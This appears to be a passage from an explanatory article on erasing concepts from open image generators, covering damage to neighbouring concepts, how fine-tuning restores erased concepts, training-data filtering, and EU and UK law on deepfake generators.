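In practice, $\kappa$ is estimated as the share of a concept's samples that lie close to a sample from a neighbouring concept, such as donkey or mare for horse. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $\kappa$ is 0.89 for dogs, 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles.

They then derive a lower bound on the damage:

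$$\gamma \ge \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability, over all prompts, of still producing the erased concept, and $\gamma$ is the average shift the erasure causes in the layer's activity for other concepts. The constant $L$ (not a loss here) limits how quickly the chance of seeing a concept can change as the activity shifts. Complete erasure means $\varepsilon = 0$, so $\gamma$ can't be zero if the regions overlap at all.

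The argument is that to stop producing horses, the model must shift its activity everywhere in the horse region, which also shifts its activity for donkeys because the two regions overlap.

This argument is persuasive for donkeys but less so for the formula as written, which averages over all other concepts. Mares, ponies and donkeys overlap with 81% of the horse region, but that doesn't mean 81% of other prompts fall in it. In a model that can generate thousands of unrelated things, hardly any other prompts would, and the average shift could be tiny. The proof needs an additional regularity assumption at this step. The bound makes most sense as a statement about close neighbours.

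Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles. This table gives averages for seven of them and expresses recognition of neighbouring and unrelated concepts as a percentage of the original model's.

| Method | Target absent when prompted by name (%) | Neighbours kept (%) | Unrelated concepts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
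| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| CPE | 99.6 | 71.9 | 99.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| SalUn | 93.7 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

TRUST and CPE both include steps meant to protect other concepts, but none of the thirteen methods scored both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on preserving neighbouring concepts. Testing only unrelated concepts would miss this problem, because AdvUnlearn and CPE keep nearly all of them but lose more than a quarter of the neighbouring ones.

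STEREO is the best test of the role of overlap, because it erased nearly everything. It shifted the activity of neighbouring concepts by 75.9 units when the target was castles and by 257.0 when it was dogs, which is 3.4 times as much, compared with the 3.3 times predicted from the overlap values. This match depends heavily on castles, though, because the other four targets have overlap values between 0.77 and 0.89. When Wang and colleagues added five targets with overlap values spread more evenly between 0.37 and 0.83, average neighbour preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%.

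The overlap value also varies with the generation step and the model. For castles it is 0.27 halfway through generation but 0.77 at an earlier step, and 0.72 in SDXL. A developer could use it to rank concepts within one model, but shouldn't rely much on a single value.

Li and colleagues found a similar side effect with CeFlune. After erasing Van Gogh's style, they tested the styles of five other artists. The classifier failed to recognise those styles in 22.8% of images, up from 6.2% in the original model, and their average CLIP score fell from 31.54 to 24.93. That fall is nearly as large as the seven-point drop MACE caused for artists it was meant to erase, though Li and colleagues describe the related styles as largely intact. They also found that layers selected for one concept often respond to others, sometimes from different categories.

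Wang and colleagues use "robust" to mean robust to prompts, and they tested none of the defences in the previous table, but their argument should still apply to those defences. If no prompt can make a model produce a horse after any amount of fine-tuning, no prompt can do so before fine-tuning either, so the model must at least meet the bound for prompts. Meta-Unlearning relies on the weights that an erased concept shares with its neighbours, since without them it couldn't make relearning the concept destroy those neighbours. It might therefore protect the erasure of a dog better than that of a castle, although nobody seems to have tested this.

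Erasure also seems to damage neighbouring concepts in newer models. When Wang and colleagues erased dogs, cats and castles from FLUX with ESD, the model kept only 36% to 41% of the neighbouring concepts but 95% to 99% of the unrelated ones. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so they couldn't measure overlap reliably, and it is unknown whether the damage grows with overlap as it appears to in Stable Diffusion.

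## Whether to release an erased open image model

A developer whose image generator can draw something unwanted can publish the original model, publish an erased version, train a model on filtered data and publish that, or keep the weights private and offer the model only as a service. Some of these options can be combined. Black Forest Labs filtered the training data for FLUX.2 and then suppressed the unwanted content that remained. A developer can also run a service for a few months to see what people try to do with the model before publishing the weights.

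Once a model has been trained, filtering a concept out of the training data means training again from scratch, whereas most erasure methods take a few hours or less. If somebody finds after release that an ordinary LoRA undoes the erasure, the developer can publish a better version but can't fix the copies people already have.

### Offering only a service

A service avoids that problem because the operator handles every request and can change the safeguards at any time. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 this way in 2022. OpenAI reported filtering the training data, blocking some prompts, checking the output and suspending suspicious users. Researchers still got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

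This control helps only if the operator uses it. xAI runs Grok Imagine as a service but deliberately let it produce sexual video. In late December 2025, people began misusing its image-editing feature on a large scale, and an analyst counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour. A carefully filtered open model might well do less harm than a service run like that.

If the model is offered only as a service, people also lose most of what they want from open models. Illustrators can't run it on their own computers or fine-tune it as they like, and researchers can't examine its weights. Kamachee and colleagues list open safety research and less concentrated power among the benefits of open weights, and they don't conclude that open models do more harm than good.

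### The case for erasing before release

Most people who download a model probably use it unmodified. The hub counts are consistent with this, since popular checkpoints get millions of downloads a month and users upload far fewer LoRAs, though people don't have to upload what they train. Four minutes of training would restore the concept, but that makes little difference to anyone who uses the model unmodified.

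Products built on an erased model also start with the concept erased. Customers of a greeting-card app built on one, for example, can't load a LoRA to bring the concept back. Erasure also makes the model less likely to produce the concept by accident, as it did in Gandikota and colleagues' benchmark test.

Erasure also means that users have to restore the concept deliberately. A bored teenager can type a prompt into the original model and see what happens, but with an erased model he first has to find or train a file that restores the concept. Kamachee and colleagues emphasize this because many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are minors with little technical skill.

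Their main evidence that such obstacles work comes from digital piracy. One study they cite found that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined users could still find the pirated copies. This supports removing files from hubs more than it supports erasure, because the search engines made the content harder to find without changing it. Also, people who give up on pirating a film can buy it, but someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no legal alternative.

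### Objections and replies

Opponents of erasure can point out that only one person needs to train and publish a LoRA that restores the concept, but other users still have to find the file and have a compatible checkpoint. Hubs can make the file harder to find by removing it, though copies may survive in archives. The protection against casual users therefore depends partly on websites that the developer doesn't control.

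If the original model is already public, an erased version protects only those who choose it. Anyone can still get the unerased Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example. Kamachee and colleagues call the general form of this objection the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that safeguards reduce total harm even if some people avoid them, and that the first widely available tools shape what users expect later.

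LAION introduced LAION-5B, the dataset behind the early Stable Diffusion models, in March 2022. A researcher found child abuse material in it in December 2023, and LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. Models trained on the uncleaned data are still in common use. This is a good reason to add safeguards before a model's first release, and a reason not to expect much from erasing a concept afterwards.

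The objection is weaker for a new model that produces much better images than its predecessors. The older models remain available, but people who want the better images have to use the new one, and if its developer releases only the erased version, they can't switch to the original.

Describing a concept as erased could also give users false assurance. The greeting-card company, for example, might drop its own output filter. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing its tests and their results, including results after fine-tuning, but few developers of open generators publish such information.

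Kamachee and colleagues read the English-language reports for ten popular families of open video models. Only one report mentioned filtering sexual content from the training data, in a single sentence, and only one described testing for such content. None mentioned suppressing sexual content after training, releasing the model in stages or testing the model after fine-tuning. The researchers wrote to all ten developers and got one brief reply, which mentioned some filtering and testing but gave no details. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, finds no mention of five kinds of technical safeguard in the reports for two of the ten, Stable Video Diffusion and LTX-Video. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't report, but a customer can't rely on those.

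The last objection is that harmless fine-tuning can undo the erasure without anyone noticing. Supporters of erasure can answer that some methods withstand this fairly well, and that customers can recheck the model after training. But that check requires the developer to disclose which concepts it erased. Publishing the list also shows people what to restore, though it reveals little when the original model is public, because Deng and colleagues could identify an erased concept by comparing the original and erased checkpoints.

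### One million users

How much these objections matter depends on who causes the harm. The following model uses invented numbers throughout. Suppose a developer publishes an erased model and a million people use it. If they want the concept, 1% of them would train it back themselves, and 20% would download a ready-made file. Assume that the 1% are part of the 20%. The users then fall into three groups:

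- 10,000 who would train the concept back,
- 190,000 who would only download a file,
- 800,000 who would do neither.

Let $t$, $d$ and $o$ be the average harm per person in these groups when they use a model that can draw the concept. Let $f$ be the share of the 190,000 who find a working file. Compared with releasing the original, erasure prevents this share of the harm:

$$\frac{190{,}000\,(1-f)\,d + 800{,}000\,o}{10{,}000\,t + 190{,}000\,d + 800{,}000\,o}$$

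| Who causes most of the harm | $t$ | $d$ | $o$ | Prevented if nobody shares a file (%) | Prevented if a quarter find one (%) | Prevented if all find one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 | 94 | 80 |
| People who would download a file | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 95 | 72 | 4 |
| People who would train | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 17 | 13 | 0.7 |

If every user causes the same small amount of harm, for instance by generating images they didn't want, erasure is clearly worthwhile. Even if every user willing to use a shared file that restores the concept finds it, the benefit falls only from 99% to 80%.

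If casual but willing users do most of the harm, the benefit of erasure could be anywhere from 4% to 95%, depending on how easily they find a shared file that restores the concept. In that case, the hub's decisions matter more than the choice of erasure method. The point about low-skill minors suggests that such users are often behind sexual deepfakes of private people. An unerased original that is already public has the same effect as a shared file, because anyone can download it and get the concept.

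If a few determined people do nearly all the harm, erasure prevents little of it, even when nobody shares a file. A developer mainly worried about these people needs a different safeguard.

How much harm an erasure prevents also depends on whether it survives app makers' training. Suppose a single app serves 400,000 of the 800,000 ordinary users, and its maker fine-tunes the image model on harmless pictures, which brings the concept back. If everyone causes equal harm and every willing user finds the file, the share of harm prevented falls from 80% to 40%.

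The formula omits two drawbacks of erasure. Erasure damages neighbouring concepts for all million users, and some users may switch to a model that still has the concept, as many did after Stable Diffusion 2.0. If 300,000 of the ordinary users left, the 80% would fall to 50%. For something as harmless as a golf ball, these drawbacks would outweigh any benefit. For a painter's style, the result depends on how many people would have used it without thinking, and how much the artist minds the remaining uses.

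### Filtering the training data instead

Erasure does least against determined users, so a developer still planning a model has to consider whether filtering the training data would stop more of them. The best controlled evidence comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents about dual-use biology (biology that could also help someone cause harm) removed.

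Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training documents. The looser version passed some of them to a trained classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

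O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model on specialist documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. The team estimated that filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the best safeguards developers add after training.

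One study of language models made a comparison that is still missing for image generators. It compared models whose training data had been filtered to exclude certain topics with models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of unwanted material. When the models were fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text with no special connection to the removed topics, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on those topics didn't change. This is what one would expect if harmless training can reactivate suppressed knowledge but can't supply knowledge that a model never had.

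O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their training budget is large in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the hardware and skill to run thousands more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the dataset they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

That obstacle is much smaller for most pictures. Anybody can photograph a few dozen golf balls in an afternoon, and Ren and colleagues' art-free model learned a style from at most a few dozen paintings. To learn a specialist field, a model has to learn many separate facts, whereas a golf ball or a style has one fairly consistent look. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found therefore probably doesn't carry over to a single visual concept.

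O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when it was supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, so they recommend combining it with filtering, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. For an image model, the equivalent of the passage is a reference picture, which FLUX.2 accepts as input.

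O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. An unusual object looks more like precise knowledge, while violence may be closer to a general tendency, because a model can assemble a violent scene from people, tools and postures learned from harmless pictures.

No equally controlled experiment seems to exist for image or video models. Kamachee and colleagues write that researchers don't yet fully understand how filtering affects a diffusion model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning. Instead, they give a count of models tagged as sexual on Civitai across three generations of Stable Diffusion.

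| Base model | Strict filter on sexual content | Models tagged as sexual | Ratio to other models | Other models, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | No | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Yes, later loosened | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
| SDXL | Not reported | 19,015 | 0.69 | about 27,600 |

Kamachee and colleagues call this an empirical success for filtering, but grant that architecture and community preferences may have contributed. The last column suggests that most of the drop reflects version 2.x being less popular overall. Models tagged as sexual were about 200 times rarer for version 2.x than for 1.x, but other models were about 80 times rarer too, so the ratio of sexual models to others fell by a factor of only 2.5. Filtering may have caused some of the unpopularity. If so, the developer prevented misuse partly by losing users, which a developer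 who wants people to adopt the model wouldn't see as much of a success.

Filtering the training data can also fail. One of the ten video developers reported scoring and filtering all its training data for sexual content. Yet 62% of the sexual models that Kamachee and colleagues found for the ten families, on Civitai and an archive of it, were made for that developer's models. The developer published too little about its filter to show why.

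If a model has not yet been trained, filtering seriously harmful content out of its training data is a better foundation than relying on erasure, because harmless fine-tuning can then reactivate only what the filter missed. Erasure can deal with the remainder. If the model is already trained, erasure is much cheaper than retraining. For content that a few determined people could use to do great harm, keeping the weights private is safer than either method.

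### The EU ban from December 2026

The law now limits the developer's choice for two kinds of content. An amendment to the EU's AI Act bans certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

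The ban doesn't cover every model that could possibly produce such images. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a provider may not put a system on the market if generating this material is its intended purpose. Otherwise, the ban applies only when two conditions hold together:

1. The output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification".
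2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists data cleaning, refusal training and content filters as examples of safeguards. It doesn't mention concept erasure, but the list is open-ended. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try foreseeable workarounds that don't involve significant technical modification.

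How much erasure helps under this rule therefore depends on what counts as significant modification. Training a LoRA might qualify, since the user has to collect pictures and change how the model behaves. Loading a published LoRA takes only a few clicks, which hardly seems significant. If a regulator agreed, an erasure that a well-known LoRA undoes could be inadequate even if it works perfectly on the model as released. The part of the amendment that creates the ban doesn't define the term, and no court can have ruled on the ban because it doesn't apply yet.

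A developer could answer that the LoRA's maker supplied the forbidden ability. This argument is stronger for a filtered model than for an erased one, because the ban refers to a system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities", and an erased model may still have much of the ability from its original training.

The ban applies to AI systems, so the publisher of a bare checkpoint might also argue that the checkpoint isn't a system until someone adds software to run it. Relying on this argument would be unwise, because the recital discusses open-source releases. Under the recital, the way a provider distributes a system affects which corrections are reasonable, so developers presumably aren't expected to recall every downloaded copy.

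The ban also doesn't cover nudity that shows no identifiable person, unrealistic drawings, or images made with the depicted person's explicit consent. Developers therefore don't have to remove every nude from a model for artists or doctors. But Kamachee and colleagues point out that a model uses the same or very similar abilities to make consensual and abusive images, so erasure can't easily separate them.

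EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, criticises lawmakers in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) for rushing the bans and adding them through the wrong procedure when the AI Act already provided a legitimate one. A separate duty to mark AI-generated images applies to both erased and original systems. For systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, the deadline for this duty is also 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

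### UK offences and the position of hubs

UK law more directly targets people who make and share the tools. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images (roughly, fake intimate images of a person). A "thing" includes information in electronic form, so a LoRA can qualify. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

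The test is whether a reasonable person would think the thing was made or supplied for that use. A general image generator is unlikely to meet this test, but a LoRA published specifically for such images probably does. Defendants have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. Erasure would help a developer show this, although a prosecutor could ask why the developer didn't also filter the training data.

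Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a stricter offence for things made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. It covers possession as well as making and supplying, with a maximum sentence of five years. In late August 2026, neither section 72 nor the matching provisions for Northern Ireland and Scotland in Part 5 were in force.

A hub doesn't commit either offence by storing a user's file if it doesn't know what the file is and removes it promptly once it finds out. This gives hubs a reason to act on reports, but not to inspect uploads in advance. The Act is stricter about finished images. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), companies must remove reported non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours and prevent people from uploading them again. The EU ban covers putting a system on the market, putting it into service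 and using it, and doesn't mention hosting.

Section 250 of the UK Act makes a company criminally liable too when its senior managers commit offences while acting for it, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley.

An Arkansas law of April 2025, mentioned by Kamachee and colleagues, comes closest in the United States to directly requiring developers to build in safeguards. It lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make illegal deepfakes if the developer had no reasonable safeguards in place.

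### Who answers when fine-tuning brings a concept back

Suppose a developer publishes a model after erasing its ability to generate banned content. A clothing company fine-tunes the model on catalogue photos and offers the result in an app, and the ability returns although nobody intended it.

Under the EU ban, the company would probably be responsible for the app, because it puts that system on the market or into service. The conditions about foreseeable output and adequate safeguards then apply to the fine-tuned system. Several studies of resurgence have been published, so it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the erased concept's return. The company could still meet the conditions with a good output filter, since the ban requires adequate safeguards but doesn't require them to be in the weights.

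The developer might also have to answer for its own release. A regulator could decide that fine-tuning on catalogue photos is an ordinary use of an open model, not a significant technical modification. The developer would then have to show its safeguards were adequate against such use, and tests run only on the unmodified model would be poor evidence.

Customers who come across the content by accident face much less legal risk. The EU ban applies to users only if they use the system to make such material, and the recital specifically excludes accidental output.

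The AI Act has a rule for transferring responsibility, but it mostly concerns systems classed as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. Under the amended Article 25, when someone turns a system into a high-risk one, the first provider is no longer considered responsible for that specific system. The first provider must still tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, unless the first provider had clearly ruled out such a change. An ordinary image generator usually isn't high-risk, so this rule doesn't settle the clothing company's case.

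In the UK, if an erased concept returned without the company noticing, the company probably wouldn't be guilty of supplying an intimate-image generator, because a reasonable person wouldn't think it had made the app for that use. Its legal position would be weaker if it kept offering the app after complaints. Under the child abuse offence, a supplier has a defence only if it neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was supplying.

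None of these rules applies if the concept that returns is a golf ball or a painter's style. The outcome then depends on the licence, any contract between developer and customer, and perhaps copyright law. A contract could require the developer to disclose which concepts it erased and which kinds of fine-tuning it tested, and require the customer to retest for those concepts before launch. Retesting for a harmless concept takes a few hundred prompts and a classifier, which is much less work than the fine-tuning.
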